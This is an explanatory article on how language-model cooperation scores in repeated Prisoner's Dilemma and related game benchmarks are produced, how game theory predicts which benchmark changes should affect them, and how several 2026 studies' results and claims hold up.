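# How far language-model cooperation scores depend on the benchmark, and how to validate repeated-game benchmarks

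## What a repeated-game cooperation score measures

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, increasingly act for people in dealings with other people and programs. To find out how the models behave when interests partly conflict, researchers have them play games from economics and count how often they cooperate. A benchmark is a fixed set of such games, with rules for running and scoring them. Scores change when the benchmark changes, sometimes by a lot, yet people cite them as facts about the models, saying for example that one cooperates 70% of the time. It therefore helps to know how a score is produced before relying on it.

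### The game, and what repetition adds

Most of this work uses the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets the reward R, 3 points. If both defect, each gets P, 1 point. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff T, 5 points, and the cooperator gets S, 0 points. A player earns more by defecting whether the other cooperates (5 against 3) or defects (1 against 0), yet both players do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S create the same dilemma. In a game played only once, a player who cares only about points should defect.

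In a repeated game, a move can affect how the opponent plays later. Suppose the opponent cooperates until the first defection against it and then defects for good. Defecting against it gains a player 2 points in that round but loses 2 in every later round. Whether defecting raises the player's total depends on how many rounds are likely to follow, and game theory gives the exact threshold. If both players know which round is the last, they have nothing to lose by defecting in it, so they also have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the first. This argument is called backward induction. Many experiments avoid a known ending by using a continuation probability, the chance after each round that another follows.

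The unforgiving opponent in that example plays a strategy called grim trigger. Tit-for-tat, which won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournament in 1980, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The always-defect strategy never cooperates. Benchmarks often have a model play against fixed, programmed strategies like these. Otherwise, the model plays against copies of itself (self-play) or different models (cross-play).

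Some benchmarks add other games with a similar conflict between private and common gain. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses three besides the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the public goods game, players choose whether to pay into a pool that grows and is then split equally among everyone, including those who paid nothing. In the trust game, one player decides whether to send money, which is then multiplied, to a second player, who decides whether to share the proceeds. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price, and the one with the lower price receives a bonus taken from the other, so each has a reason to undercut the other until both name the lowest price allowed.

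### One round, as a model meets it

Language models take text as input, so researchers have to describe the game in words. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) wrote the payoff table as sentences and added the history of play and a question. They sent this prompt to the model in each of ten rounds, with the history updated each time.

*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) prints a complete prompt. The prompt starts with the rules: players A and B, two actions called "Cooperate" and "Defect", the points for each of the four outcomes (the same 5, 3, 1 and 0 as above) and a total of 100 rounds. It then gives the objective, which is to get as many points as possible in the long run, and a log with the moves and points of recent rounds, running totals and the current round number. It ends with an instruction to answer in JSON,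 a structured text format, with one field for the action and one for the reason. A parser extracts the move from the action field, and the program awards the points and adds a line to the log. If the parser misreads a reply, the data can include a move the model never made.

Other studies follow the same outline but differ in the details. The prompts in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) never use the words "cooperate" and "defect". The standard prompt in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), which compares 25 models on 38 games, doesn't use them either. The table gives each study's main repeated-game setting. The history window is the number of past rounds the model sees.

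| Study | Names of the moves | History window | What the model learns about length | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fontana and colleagues | Cooperate, Defect | last 10 rounds, plus totals | 100 rounds | JSON with move and reason |
| Pal and colleagues | L, R | previous round | "several rounds" | one letter, no explanation |
| Affonso | a random pair of letters, such as J and F | all rounds so far | exact number, usually ten | a letter, with any reasoning text kept |
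| Tewolde and colleagues | A0, A1 | last 3 rounds | 80% chance of another round | a percentage for each move |

In *CoopEval*, the model gives a probability for each move, and the software draws one move from those probabilities. Even if the model gives cooperation and defection a 50% probability each, the record shows only the move that was drawn.

### Scores that disagree

Take an invented game of eight rounds between two models, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

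| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | C | C | C | D | D | D | D | D | |
| Model B | C | C | D | C | C | D | D | D | |
| A's points | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 19 |
| B's points | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 14 |

The most common score is the cooperation rate, the share of a model's decisions in which it takes the cooperative action. A scores 3 out of 8, or 38%, and B scores 50%. By this measure B is more cooperative, even though it was the first to defect, in round 3.

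Normalised payoff rescales points so that 0 is what each player gets if all defect and 1 is what each gets if all cooperate. For this game, it is the average points per round minus P, all divided by R − P. A averages 2.375 points, which gives 0.69, and B averages 1.75, which gives 0.38, so their order has flipped. A's lead comes from rounds 4 and 5, when B went back to cooperating and A took 5 points each time, so a high payoff needn't mean cooperative play. Normalised payoff can even exceed 1. In *CoopEval*, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, run without reasoning, averaged 1.14 when players could sign contracts to pay one another. The measure works well for putting games with different points on one scale.

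A third approach splits the cooperation rate by what the opponent did in the previous round. A cooperated in 2 of the 4 rounds after B had cooperated, and in none of the 3 after B had defected. B cooperated in 2 of the 3 rounds after A had cooperated, and in 1 of the 4 after A had defected. These conditional rates show more about how a model treats its partner, and how much its overall rate depends on its opponents. Affonso reports an overall cooperation rate of 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but 92.8% after the opponent cooperated and 4.5% after it defected. If those two rates held against every opponent, the model would cooperate about 93% of the time with steady cooperators and under 5% with steady defectors, excluding first moves. The overall rate falls between the two because the model faced a mix of opponents.

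Finally, one can try to identify the strategy behind the moves. Grim trigger predicts all eight of A's moves, tit-for-tat predicts six, and always defect predicts five. For B, grim trigger and tit-for-tat tie at six. Fontana and colleagues do this by statistically estimating how well each of several known strategies accounts for the recorded games. This approach is limited because a record contains only the situations that came up. If B had cooperated throughout, for example, grim trigger and tit-for-tat would have predicted the same moves for A.

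Pal and colleagues avoid this problem by asking each model directly what it would do in five situations, 50 times each: the first round, and a later round after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous one. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 defected only when the other player had just exploited it. OpenAI's GPT-4o cooperated in the first round and after mutual cooperation, and defected in every other case. This difference would not show up in their cooperation rates. When the researchers had the five models play each other and themselves for ten rounds, after telling them the game would last at least that long, every model cooperated in every round. However, a model's answers about a described past may differ from how it plays in an actual game, and one previous round may be too little history to capture its strategy.

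### Reliability and construct validity

A cooperation score is reliable if measuring again under the same conditions would give about the same result. Reliability is a concern with language models because they usually pick their words partly at random. Studies vary a lot in how many times they repeat a measurement. Fontana and colleagues ran 100 games for each condition, while Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of players, game and rules three times and say that the strong signals come from the aggregated results.

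Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property it is said to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a construct as a theoretical quantity that can't be measured directly, as a person's height can. Cooperativeness is one such quantity. In *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) trace the steps from a phenomenon to a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim about the phenomenon. Here the phenomenon is cooperativeness, the task might be ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the metric might be the cooperation rate. A flaw at any step can undermine the claim. Only 16% of the benchmarks in the review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only about 53% came with any evidence of construct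 validity.

A score can be consistent without measuring cooperation. A model that always picks the first option in the prompt would score 100% every time if cooperation were always listed first. Affonso shuffles the order of the options for this sort of reason. A less obvious problem is that a model may misread the game, and one that can't follow the log may look forgiving. Fontana and colleagues quizzed their models on the rules, the log and the totals. For most questions, the models answered correctly 80 to 100% of the time, but only after revisions to the prompt. Without running totals, Meta's Llama 2 had to add up the points itself and did badly.

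Psychologists also check whether a score agrees with other measures of the same construct (convergent validity) and stays distinct from measures of different constructs (discriminant validity). Affonso found that models with high cooperation rates demand about as much in bargaining games as other models do, and concluded that cooperation and toughness in negotiation are separate traits. That may be right, but someone who expected a cooperative model to leave more for the other side could take the same result as evidence that the cooperation rate doesn't measure cooperativeness. The data can't show which interpretation is correct, because that depends on what "cooperative" was supposed to cover, which researchers have to decide before the test.

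### Four claims that people make from a score

A cooperation score can support four claims, each of which needs more evidence than the one before. The first is about how the model acts under the benchmark's prompt. The second is that the model has a general disposition to cooperate. The third is that it is more cooperative than another model or an earlier generation. The fourth is that deployed agents built on it will behave the same way.

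A claim about how a model behaves under a particular prompt needs only enough repetitions and a working parser, as long as it states the conditions tested. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares strategies that models produced under aggressive, cooperative and neutral attitudes. For the model it lists as Claude 4.6, each cooperation score is correct for the pair of attitudes tested but is not an overall score for the model. The score is 0 when aggressive strategies meet each other, 0.29 when an aggressive strategy meets a neutral one, and 1 when both are neutral.

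A general disposition to cooperate would have to show up across wordings, opponents and games. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls language models "surprisingly cooperative" in the Prisoner's Dilemma, relying on a study by Fontana and colleagues. That study tested three models, all now old, with one set of payoffs and opponents that moved at random. Fontana and colleagues acknowledge these limits. One of the three models, Llama 3, cooperated less than 30% of the time unless the opponent always cooperated. The survey also describes GPT-4 as unforgiving, which makes its general claim harder to defend.

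A cooperation score also depends on the objective stated in the prompt. When Pal and colleagues added "Maximize your own number of points" to their neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had all mostly cooperated in the first round, switched to defecting almost always. Fontana's prompt and the *CoopEval* prompts already include a similar line, so apparent selfishness on those benchmarks may partly be the models following instructions.

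Comparing two models requires this kind of evidence for both, plus a check that their ranking holds when conditions change. Affonso reports that cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over successive generations of OpenAI's models, while it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% for Google's. The OpenAI series runs from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano, each the smallest tested model in its family. GPT-5.4, which is newer and larger, scored 48.4%. Affonso calls this a partial recovery, but most of the drop would disappear if the series ended with GPT-5.4.

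The models didn't all face the same opponents either. Sixteen of them, mostly cheaper ones, played each other and themselves as well as fixed opponents, with five games per pairing. Nine frontier models, including GPT-5.4, played only fixed opponents, once for each game and opponent. This difference could easily change the order of models in the middle of the table. It probably matters little at the extremes, since GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after its opponent had cooperated.

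The claim about deployed agents extrapolates furthest from the game. Affonso imagines a firm that replaces GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini as its purchasing agent and gets a model that "defects 33 times more frequently". That figure is wrong. In the paper's own data, GPT-4o Mini defected in 49.7% of decisions and GPT-5 Mini in 93.7%, which is less than twice as often. The number 33 is roughly the ratio between the *cooperation* rates of GPT-4o Mini and a different model, GPT-5 Nano. Even the correct figures wouldn't support the claim, because a purchasing agent has instructions from its employer, a supplier who writes back, and many more options than J and F. Affonso lists natural-language negotiation among the settings still untested, and reports that the planned runs with cover stories and different goals did not take place at scale.

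## What game theory says should change a score, and what should not

A cooperation score must pass two kinds of check before it can support claims about a model's disposition. An invariance check tests whether the score stays the same under changes to the benchmark that leave the game strategically the same, such as renaming the moves. A responsiveness check tests whether the score moves when the incentives, the opponent or the length of the game change in a way that ought to matter.

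Passing only invariance checks or only responsiveness checks proves little. A model that always cooperates regardless of the prompt, or one that picks its moves at random, would pass every invariance check. A model whose answers change with any edit to the prompt could pass a responsiveness check by luck. To design both kinds of check, researchers need to know which changes should affect the score, and they can work out much of this from game theory.

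### Changes that leave the game the same

Renaming "Cooperate" and "Defect" to J and F, or swapping their order in the prompt, doesn't change how many points each player earns from any pair of choices. Any strategy for the original game therefore works equally well in the changed version.

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number also leaves the game the same. For example, doubling the payoffs (5, 3, 1, 0), in the order T, R, P, S, gives (10, 6, 2, 0). Defecting on a cooperator now gains a player 4 points instead of 2, but the player also loses 4 points instead of 2 in each round where mutual defection replaces mutual cooperation. All gains and losses double, so whichever plan earned more before still earns more. Adding the same number to every payoff doesn't change the game either, provided the players can't affect how many rounds there are, because a player receives that number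 in every round whatever it does. Subtracting 5 from each of the original payoffs therefore turns them into fines of 0, 2, 4 and 5 without altering the game.

This means two numbers are enough to describe any Prisoner's Dilemma. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey of experiments with people, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) rescale the payoffs so that mutual defection gives 0 and mutual cooperation gives 1, as normalised payoff does. The two remaining numbers are the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator, g = (T−R)/(R−P), and the loss from cooperating with a defector, ℓ = (P−S)/(R−P). For (5, 3, 1, 0) and its double, g is 1 and ℓ is 0.5. For (3, 2, 1, 0), the payoffs in *CoopEval*, both are 1. No rescaling turns that game into the other two, so a model may have good reason to play it differently.

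All this assumes that the player cares only about points. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, spell out that the prediction of no change holds for an agent that values nothing beyond the stated payoffs and ignores how large or small the numbers look. Suppose instead that a model treats betraying a partner as being as bad as losing 3 points. In a single round against a cooperator, it would cooperate when defecting gains 2 points and defect when defecting gains 4. The model would fail the check even though its behaviour is consistent.

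People in laboratory experiments come close to passing this test. Dal Bó and Fréchette added the scale and the constant to their statistical analysis and found that neither had a significant effect on cooperation. But Han and colleagues cite other research in which people's cooperation changed with the size of the stakes, though usually modestly.

### How likely another round has to be

If the continuation probability is δ, the expected number of rounds is 1/(1−δ). Suppose the other player uses grim trigger, which stops cooperating for good after a single defection. A player who always cooperates earns R in every round, so its expected total is R/(1−δ).

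A player who defects straight away earns T once and then P in every later round, for an expected total of T + δP/(1−δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1−δ and rearranging gives the grim-trigger condition:

δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

For (5, 3, 1, 0), the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At that value, cooperating and defecting both have an expected total of 6 points. The doubled payoffs give 4/8 and *CoopEval*'s give 1/2, so all three have the same threshold even though *CoopEval*'s is a different game.

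The calculation leaves out S because it assumes that the partner will cooperate until provoked. A player who isn't sure of that also has to consider the cost of cooperating with a defector. One way to include this cost is to imagine that the partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect. Cooperation is called risk dominant if grim trigger is the better choice against that mixture. Comparing expected totals as before gives

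δ ≥ (T+P−S−R)/(T−S).

The table shows both thresholds. The last row uses the penalties from Han and colleagues (0, 2, 6 and 10), each subtracted from 10 to convert it to points.

| T, R, P, S | g | ℓ | Grim-trigger threshold | Risk-dominance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 10, 6, 2, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 10, 8, 4, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.6 |

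Two games can therefore share either threshold but differ in the other. For example, with a continuation probability of 0.63, cooperation is risk dominant under (5, 3, 1, 0) but not under (3, 2, 1, 0).

### How well the thresholds predict what people do

In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011), 266 students each played dozens of repeated games for money, with a new random partner for each game. T, P and S stayed at 50, 25 and 12 points, while R and the continuation probability varied between groups. The last two columns show how often people cooperated in the first round of a game.

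| R | Grim-trigger threshold | Risk-dominance threshold | Cooperation at δ = 0.5 | Cooperation at δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 10% | 26% |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 19% | 61% |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 39% | 85% |

Cooperation stayed at 26% or less wherever it wasn't risk dominant, even in the two groups that met the grim-trigger condition. Where it was risk dominant, cooperation ranged from 39% to 85%, so risk dominance clearly helps but doesn't guarantee that most people will cooperate.

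A larger dataset supports this. In *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder analysed 161 experimental sessions with 2,612 people. Cooperation averaged 10.5% when the continuation probability was below the grim-trigger threshold, 18.6% when it was between the grim-trigger and risk-dominance thresholds, and 53.6% when it was above the risk-dominance threshold. They then predicted average cooperation in sessions left out of the analysis. Using only the distance between the continuation probability and the risk-dominance threshold reduced the squared error by 63% compared with guessing the same average every time, although the typical error was still about 14 percentage points. A model of how people learn from earlier games reduced the squared error by 73%.

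Predictions are weakest near the threshold, where early luck with partners can lead similar groups to different levels of cooperation. In simulations of such cases, the middle 90% of results ranged from 0% to 79% cooperation even after 10,000 repeated games.

How far a game lies from the threshold also matters. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, 2025) describes a related measure, the range of beliefs about the partner for which always defecting is the better choice. Experiments have validated this measure for two players. At *CoopEval*'s continuation probability of 0.8, cooperating is the better choice if a player believes there is at least a 25% chance that its partner will play grim trigger rather than always defect. With payoffs of (5, 3, 1, 0), a 14% chance would be enough. These measures may not apply to games in which the players can talk first.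 *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication* (Andres, 2024) proposes a different threshold for such games and reports experiments in which it helped to predict cooperation.

The biggest caveat for language models is that people respond more strongly to the continuation probability once they have experience. From the data in their survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate the effect of raising that probability from about 0.1 to 0.9 in a game with g and ℓ both at 0.5. First-round cooperation rises from 49% to 62% in people's first repeated game, and from 20% to 81% in their fifteenth. A model whose prompt contains only the current game is closer to a beginner, although it may have learned a lot about the Prisoner's Dilemma in training. If its cooperation rate hardly changes with the continuation probability, it is responding weakly to incentives, but first-time human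 players do too.

### Known and hidden endings

The thresholds apply when each round may be followed by another. If both players know which round is last, backward induction applies instead and predicts no cooperation, however long the game is.

Han and colleagues tell their models that the game has ten rounds, and Fontana's and Affonso's prompts also give the exact length, so all three meet one condition for backward induction, a known ending. Backward induction also requires each player to care only about points, expect the other to do the same, expect the other to expect it, and so on. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) describes a 1982 explanation by the economist David Kreps and his co-authors for why people cooperate anyway. If a player thinks its partner might be the kind who returns cooperation, cooperating for a while can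 be the best choice even for someone who cares only about points.

Embrey and colleagues reanalysed five earlier experiments and ran a new one. People gradually learned to cooperate with cooperative partners until some late round and then defect, and with practice they began defecting earlier. This shift was slow, and in games of eight or ten rounds, first-round cooperation rose with experience. A model that cooperates for eight rounds out of ten and then defects therefore behaves much like a person with some practice.

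Backward induction doesn't work when the ending is hidden, because the players don't know which round is the last. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) first judged models against the prediction of constant defection, but withdrew that comparison when they saw that it assumed a known ending. Their games used the payoffs (5, 3, 1, 0) and always ended after 15 rounds, but the prompt gave only the current round number. The models' high cooperation, which averaged between 89% and 95% even late in the game, therefore no longer counted as a departure from the theory. If the models had known that the game could last at most 15 rounds, backward induction would have applied again, starting from round 15.

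When the ending is hidden, the model has to guess how likely another round is, and the researcher doesn't know its guess. Two models with identical priorities could score differently because one expects a long game and the other a short one. Stating a continuation probability, as *CoopEval* does, removes much of this uncertainty.

### Why no single cooperation rate is correct

Suppose two players use the payoffs (5, 3, 1, 0) with a continuation probability of 0.8. Three arrangements are equilibria, meaning that neither player can do better by changing its strategy alone. If both play grim trigger, they cooperate in every round, and the cooperation rate is 100%. If both always defect, the rate is 0%, and neither gains by switching because cooperating with a constant defector only loses points. They can also take turns exploiting each other, with a threat to defect forever if anyone breaks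 the pattern. The rate is then 50%, and each player averages roughly 2.5 points a round, which is more than the 1 point from mutual defection.

The general result, called the folk theorem, is that if the future matters enough, an equilibrium can produce any average payoffs that the players could jointly reach, as long as each player gets more than it could secure on its own (P in the Prisoner's Dilemma). This holds even for subgame-perfect equilibria, in which every threat would still be worth carrying out if the occasion arose.

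Theory therefore doesn't justify treating 100% as the rational cooperation score in a repeated game, or treating cooperation as a mistake. When the continuation probability is below the grim-trigger threshold, players who care only about points can't sustain cooperation in every round, though they may still be able to take turns. Above the threshold they can cooperate, but the theory doesn't require them to. Theory alone therefore can't justify a responsiveness check that requires cooperation to rise with the continuation probability, because that expectation comes partly from the experiments with people.

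A repeated game has a definite right answer if the benchmark tells the model exactly which strategy it faces. Against tit-for-tat with a continuation probability of 0.6, always cooperating under (5, 3, 1, 0) earns an expected 7.5 points. Alternating between defection and cooperation, starting with defection, earns 7.8, and always defecting earns 6.5. Under (3, 2, 1, 0), the same three plans earn 5, 4.7 and 4.5. A model that cooperates in every other round of the first game and every round of the second would be playing both well.

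### Objections to strict invariance

Some researchers would argue that a change of wording should sometimes matter. A person who hears the other player called a "partner" rather than an "opponent" learns something about what to expect and how others expect them to behave. Han and colleagues cite a proposal that the description of an action directly affects people's preferences, independently of the action's outcome. Models trained on human writing could learn to respond to wording in the same way, and cooperating more with a "partner" might then be sensible.

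This is a good argument against calling every effect of wording an error. But it also implies that the score describes the model's response to a game and its wording together, so results from one wording can't establish a general disposition. The argument applies only to words that carry relevant information. It could justify a change in the score after a new cover story, but it gives no reason for a model to cooperate more because cooperation is called J instead of F or is listed first.

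The other objection concerns payoff scale. In quantal response models, players make mistakes, but they make fewer of them when more is at stake. The usual version gives the probability of cooperating as

exp(λU<sub>C</sub>) / [exp(λU<sub>C</sub>) + exp(λU<sub>D</sub>)],

where U<sub>C</sub> and U<sub>D</sub> are the expected payoffs from cooperating and defecting, and λ sets how sharply the player responds to the difference. At λ = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and as λ grows the player almost always picks the better option.

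In a single round with payoffs (5, 3, 1, 0) against an opponent who is certain to defect, defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating. With λ at 1, the player cooperates 27% of the time. Doubling the payoffs widens the gap to 2 points and cuts cooperation to 12%, while dividing the original payoffs by 100 brings cooperation close to 50%. If a model's behaviour stayed the same after its payoffs doubled, its estimated λ would halve. For this reason, Pechon-Elkins and Chun warn against comparing λ between games with different payoff scales. They also note that the estimate also reflects the randomness setting used when the model generates text.

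Noisy choice could therefore explain some of the sensitivity to scale that Han and colleagues measured. It doesn't explain why renaming the moves or raising every payoff by the same amount would change a score, because neither affects the gap between U<sub>C</sub> and U<sub>D</sub>. If the model's beliefs about its opponent stay the same, scaling up the payoffs should make it choose its favoured move even more often, so this kind of noise can't explain a model that mostly cooperates at one scale and mostly defects at another.

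## How the same models score on different benchmarks

Benchmarks usually differ in several ways at once, such as the payoffs, the stated goal, how tough the opponents are and how long the game lasts. Comparing published scores can therefore show how far benchmarks disagree, but seldom why. It can also show whether a general claim about models, such as the claim that models trained to reason cooperate less, holds on more than one benchmark.

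### Affonso's 25 models

Affonso's April 2026 study covers the widest range of games. It tests 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including auctions, bargaining and coordination problems. Ten games count towards the cooperation score: four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, three public goods games and three others. In the commons dilemma, players harvest a shared stock that collapses if they take too much. In the diner's dilemma, people splitting a bill equally each choose a cheap or an expensive dish. In the El Farol bar game, each player decides whether to visit a bar that is enjoyable only if it isn't crowded.

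Affonso's main figure labels the result a Prisoner's Dilemma cooperation rate, but a note in the supplement gives it as the average over all ten games. This matters because cooperation doesn't mean the same thing in all of them. In the El Farol game, it is unclear whether going or staying at home is the cooperative move. In the "harsh" Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs are T = 7, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Two players who take turns exploiting each other would average 3.5 points a round, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation, but their cooperation rate would be only 50%.

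Cooperation rates range from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano (released in August 2025) to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The models scored similarly on coordination games, where the standard deviation was 6% of the average, compared with about 51% for the published cooperation rates. Affonso concludes that the models have similar strategic competence but differ greatly in cooperativeness, which varies by developer and changes from one model generation to the next.

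The table sorts some of the rates by product line, so that each row compares models of roughly the same size.

| Product line | Cooperation rate, oldest model first |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o Mini (July 2024) 50.3%, GPT-4.1 Mini (April 2025) 38.5%, GPT-5 Mini (August 2025) 6.3% |
| OpenAI, Nano | GPT-4.1 Nano (April 2025) 15.1%, GPT-5 Nano (August 2025) 1.5% |
| OpenAI, full size | GPT-4.1 (April 2025) 53.7%, GPT-5.3 (early 2026) 23.0%, GPT-5.4 (early 2026) 48.4% |
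| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash (early 2025) 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 Flash (mid-2025) 28.5%, Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) 56.8% |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) 35.7% |
| Anthropic, Opus | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) 70.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) 71.5% |

OpenAI's small models did become less cooperative on this benchmark, in both the Mini and the Nano line. But Affonso's series places GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-4.1 Nano one after the other, although they were released together, so it counts a 23-point difference between model sizes as a decline over time. Scores for OpenAI's full-size models fell and then recovered. The increase in cooperation across Google's three Flash models is the best-supported generational change in the study, because all three are in the same test group. Google's Pro models became less cooperative within a few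 months.

The claim about developers is weaker. Affonso writes that the developer explains more of the variation in cooperation than size, reasoning ability or generation does, but the table cited for this lists only averages and ranges. A rough calculation from the 25 published rates also casts doubt on the claim. Grouping the models by their seven developers explains about 40% of the variance between them, but using just two groups, the nine frontier models and the sixteen mostly cheaper ones, explains about 36%.

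The frontier models average 55% and the others 30%. Some of that gap may come from capability and some from the opponents, since the frontier models played only against fixed strategies. Claude Opus 4.6 was responding to cooperation in 72% of rounds after the first, and the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) in 50%. Anthropic's four frontier models take the top four places in their group, but in the cheaper group both versions of Haiku score about 40%, behind Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o Mini and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash (early 2026).

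Other researchers also find that models from different developers play differently. The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints* describes seven Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments in which researchers from King's College London and Oxford entered OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models alongside strategies such as tit-for-tat. These differences don't show that the developer matters more than a model's size or generation.

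The game counts in Affonso's paper are also inconsistent. The methods section gives 54,560 games for the cheaper group and about 3,300 for the frontier group, or nearly 57,900 in all, but the paper reports a total of 51,906. The counts in the list of models add up to 47,969 for the cheaper group, about 12% fewer than planned, although Affonso describes that part of the design as complete. Less than 1% of answers were unreadable, too few to explain the gap.

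The coverage is uneven too. The plan was the same for every frontier model, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) and GPT-5.3 have 90 cooperation games each and Gemini 3.1 Pro has 56. If most of the missing games were against friendly opponents, Gemini's score is too low. The printed confidence interval of 25.6% to 45.9% doesn't account for this kind of error. These problems don't undermine the contrast between the most and least cooperative models, but they make small differences between frontier models hard to trust. All the scores also come from one plain wording of the prompt.

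### Three patterns in the last round

Affonso describes three ways in which models behave as the announced end of a ten-round game approaches.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
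| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

"Terminal cooperators" such as Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperate in the last round of most games. "Strategic exploiters" such as Gemini 3 Pro cooperate until round 9 and then always defect. "Unconditional defectors" such as GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperate.

The patterns are real but don't follow developers as closely as Affonso suggests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation rate nearly halved in the last round, so it falls outside the first type. GPT-4.1's rate fell almost as sharply as those of the Gemini models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was cooperating in under a third of its games before it stopped altogether.

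Affonso interprets the first pattern as a sign that Anthropic's models value cooperation for its own sake. Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation rate barely changed between rounds 9 and 10, but this would also happen if the model kept copying its opponent's last move, whether or not the game was about to end. Affonso concedes that the data can't rule this out. The Gemini models' drop to zero is easier to interpret because it shows that they used the stated length of the game.

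### CoopEval and its three scores

*CoopEval*, which Tewolde and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, investigates which rules make cooperation worthwhile for self-interested players, so its prompts tell each model to maximise its own points. It tests five models in six configurations: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 (December 2025) with low reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o (May 2024), and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B (July 2025).

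In one-shot games, every entry except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, though only about 20% of the time in the public goods game. The average normalised payoff was 0.07 in one-shot games and 0.59 when the same two or three players met repeatedly.

Under another set of rules, players changed partners every round but could see their new partner's record. The average was then only 0.23 to 0.32, depending on how much of the record they saw. It reached 0.70 when players could instead hand their decision to a mediator, and 0.80 when they could sign contracts to pay one another.

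Tewolde and colleagues score each model in three ways. The first score, the mean, is the model's average payoff against an even mix of the six entries. For the second, fitness, they simulate a population in which models that earn more than average become more common and the rest rarer. A model's fitness is what it earns against the population that remains after 1,000 steps. The third, the deviation rating, treats the choice of model as a game in which each user picks a model to play for them. It ranks the models from 1 (best) to 6 by how attractive it would be to switch to each one once the users' choices reach an equilibrium.

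| Model | Repetition: mean | Fitness | Rating | Contracts: mean | Fitness | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.65 | 0.91 | 2.8 | 1.14 | 1.00 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.63 | 0.97 | 2.9 | 1.06 | 0.98 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 3.6 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 3.0 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.54 | 0.62 | 3.9 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 4.4 |
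| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.64 | 4.8 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 4.8 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's rank changes the most between measures. With contracts, it comes fifth of six by mean payoff, fourth by fitness and joint third by rating. Tewolde and colleagues attribute its low mean payoff to its being "overly nice" to Qwen3-30B and GPT-4o, which sometimes defect. As those two become rarer in the simulated population, Claude's payoff recovers. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B fell from second best when all models were equally common to second worst by the end of the simulation.

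The order of the top three models under repetition means little because their averages differ by at most 0.03, while their reported margins of error are between 0.12 and 0.14. GPT-4o's low rating is more informative because the model comes last on that score both with and without contracts.

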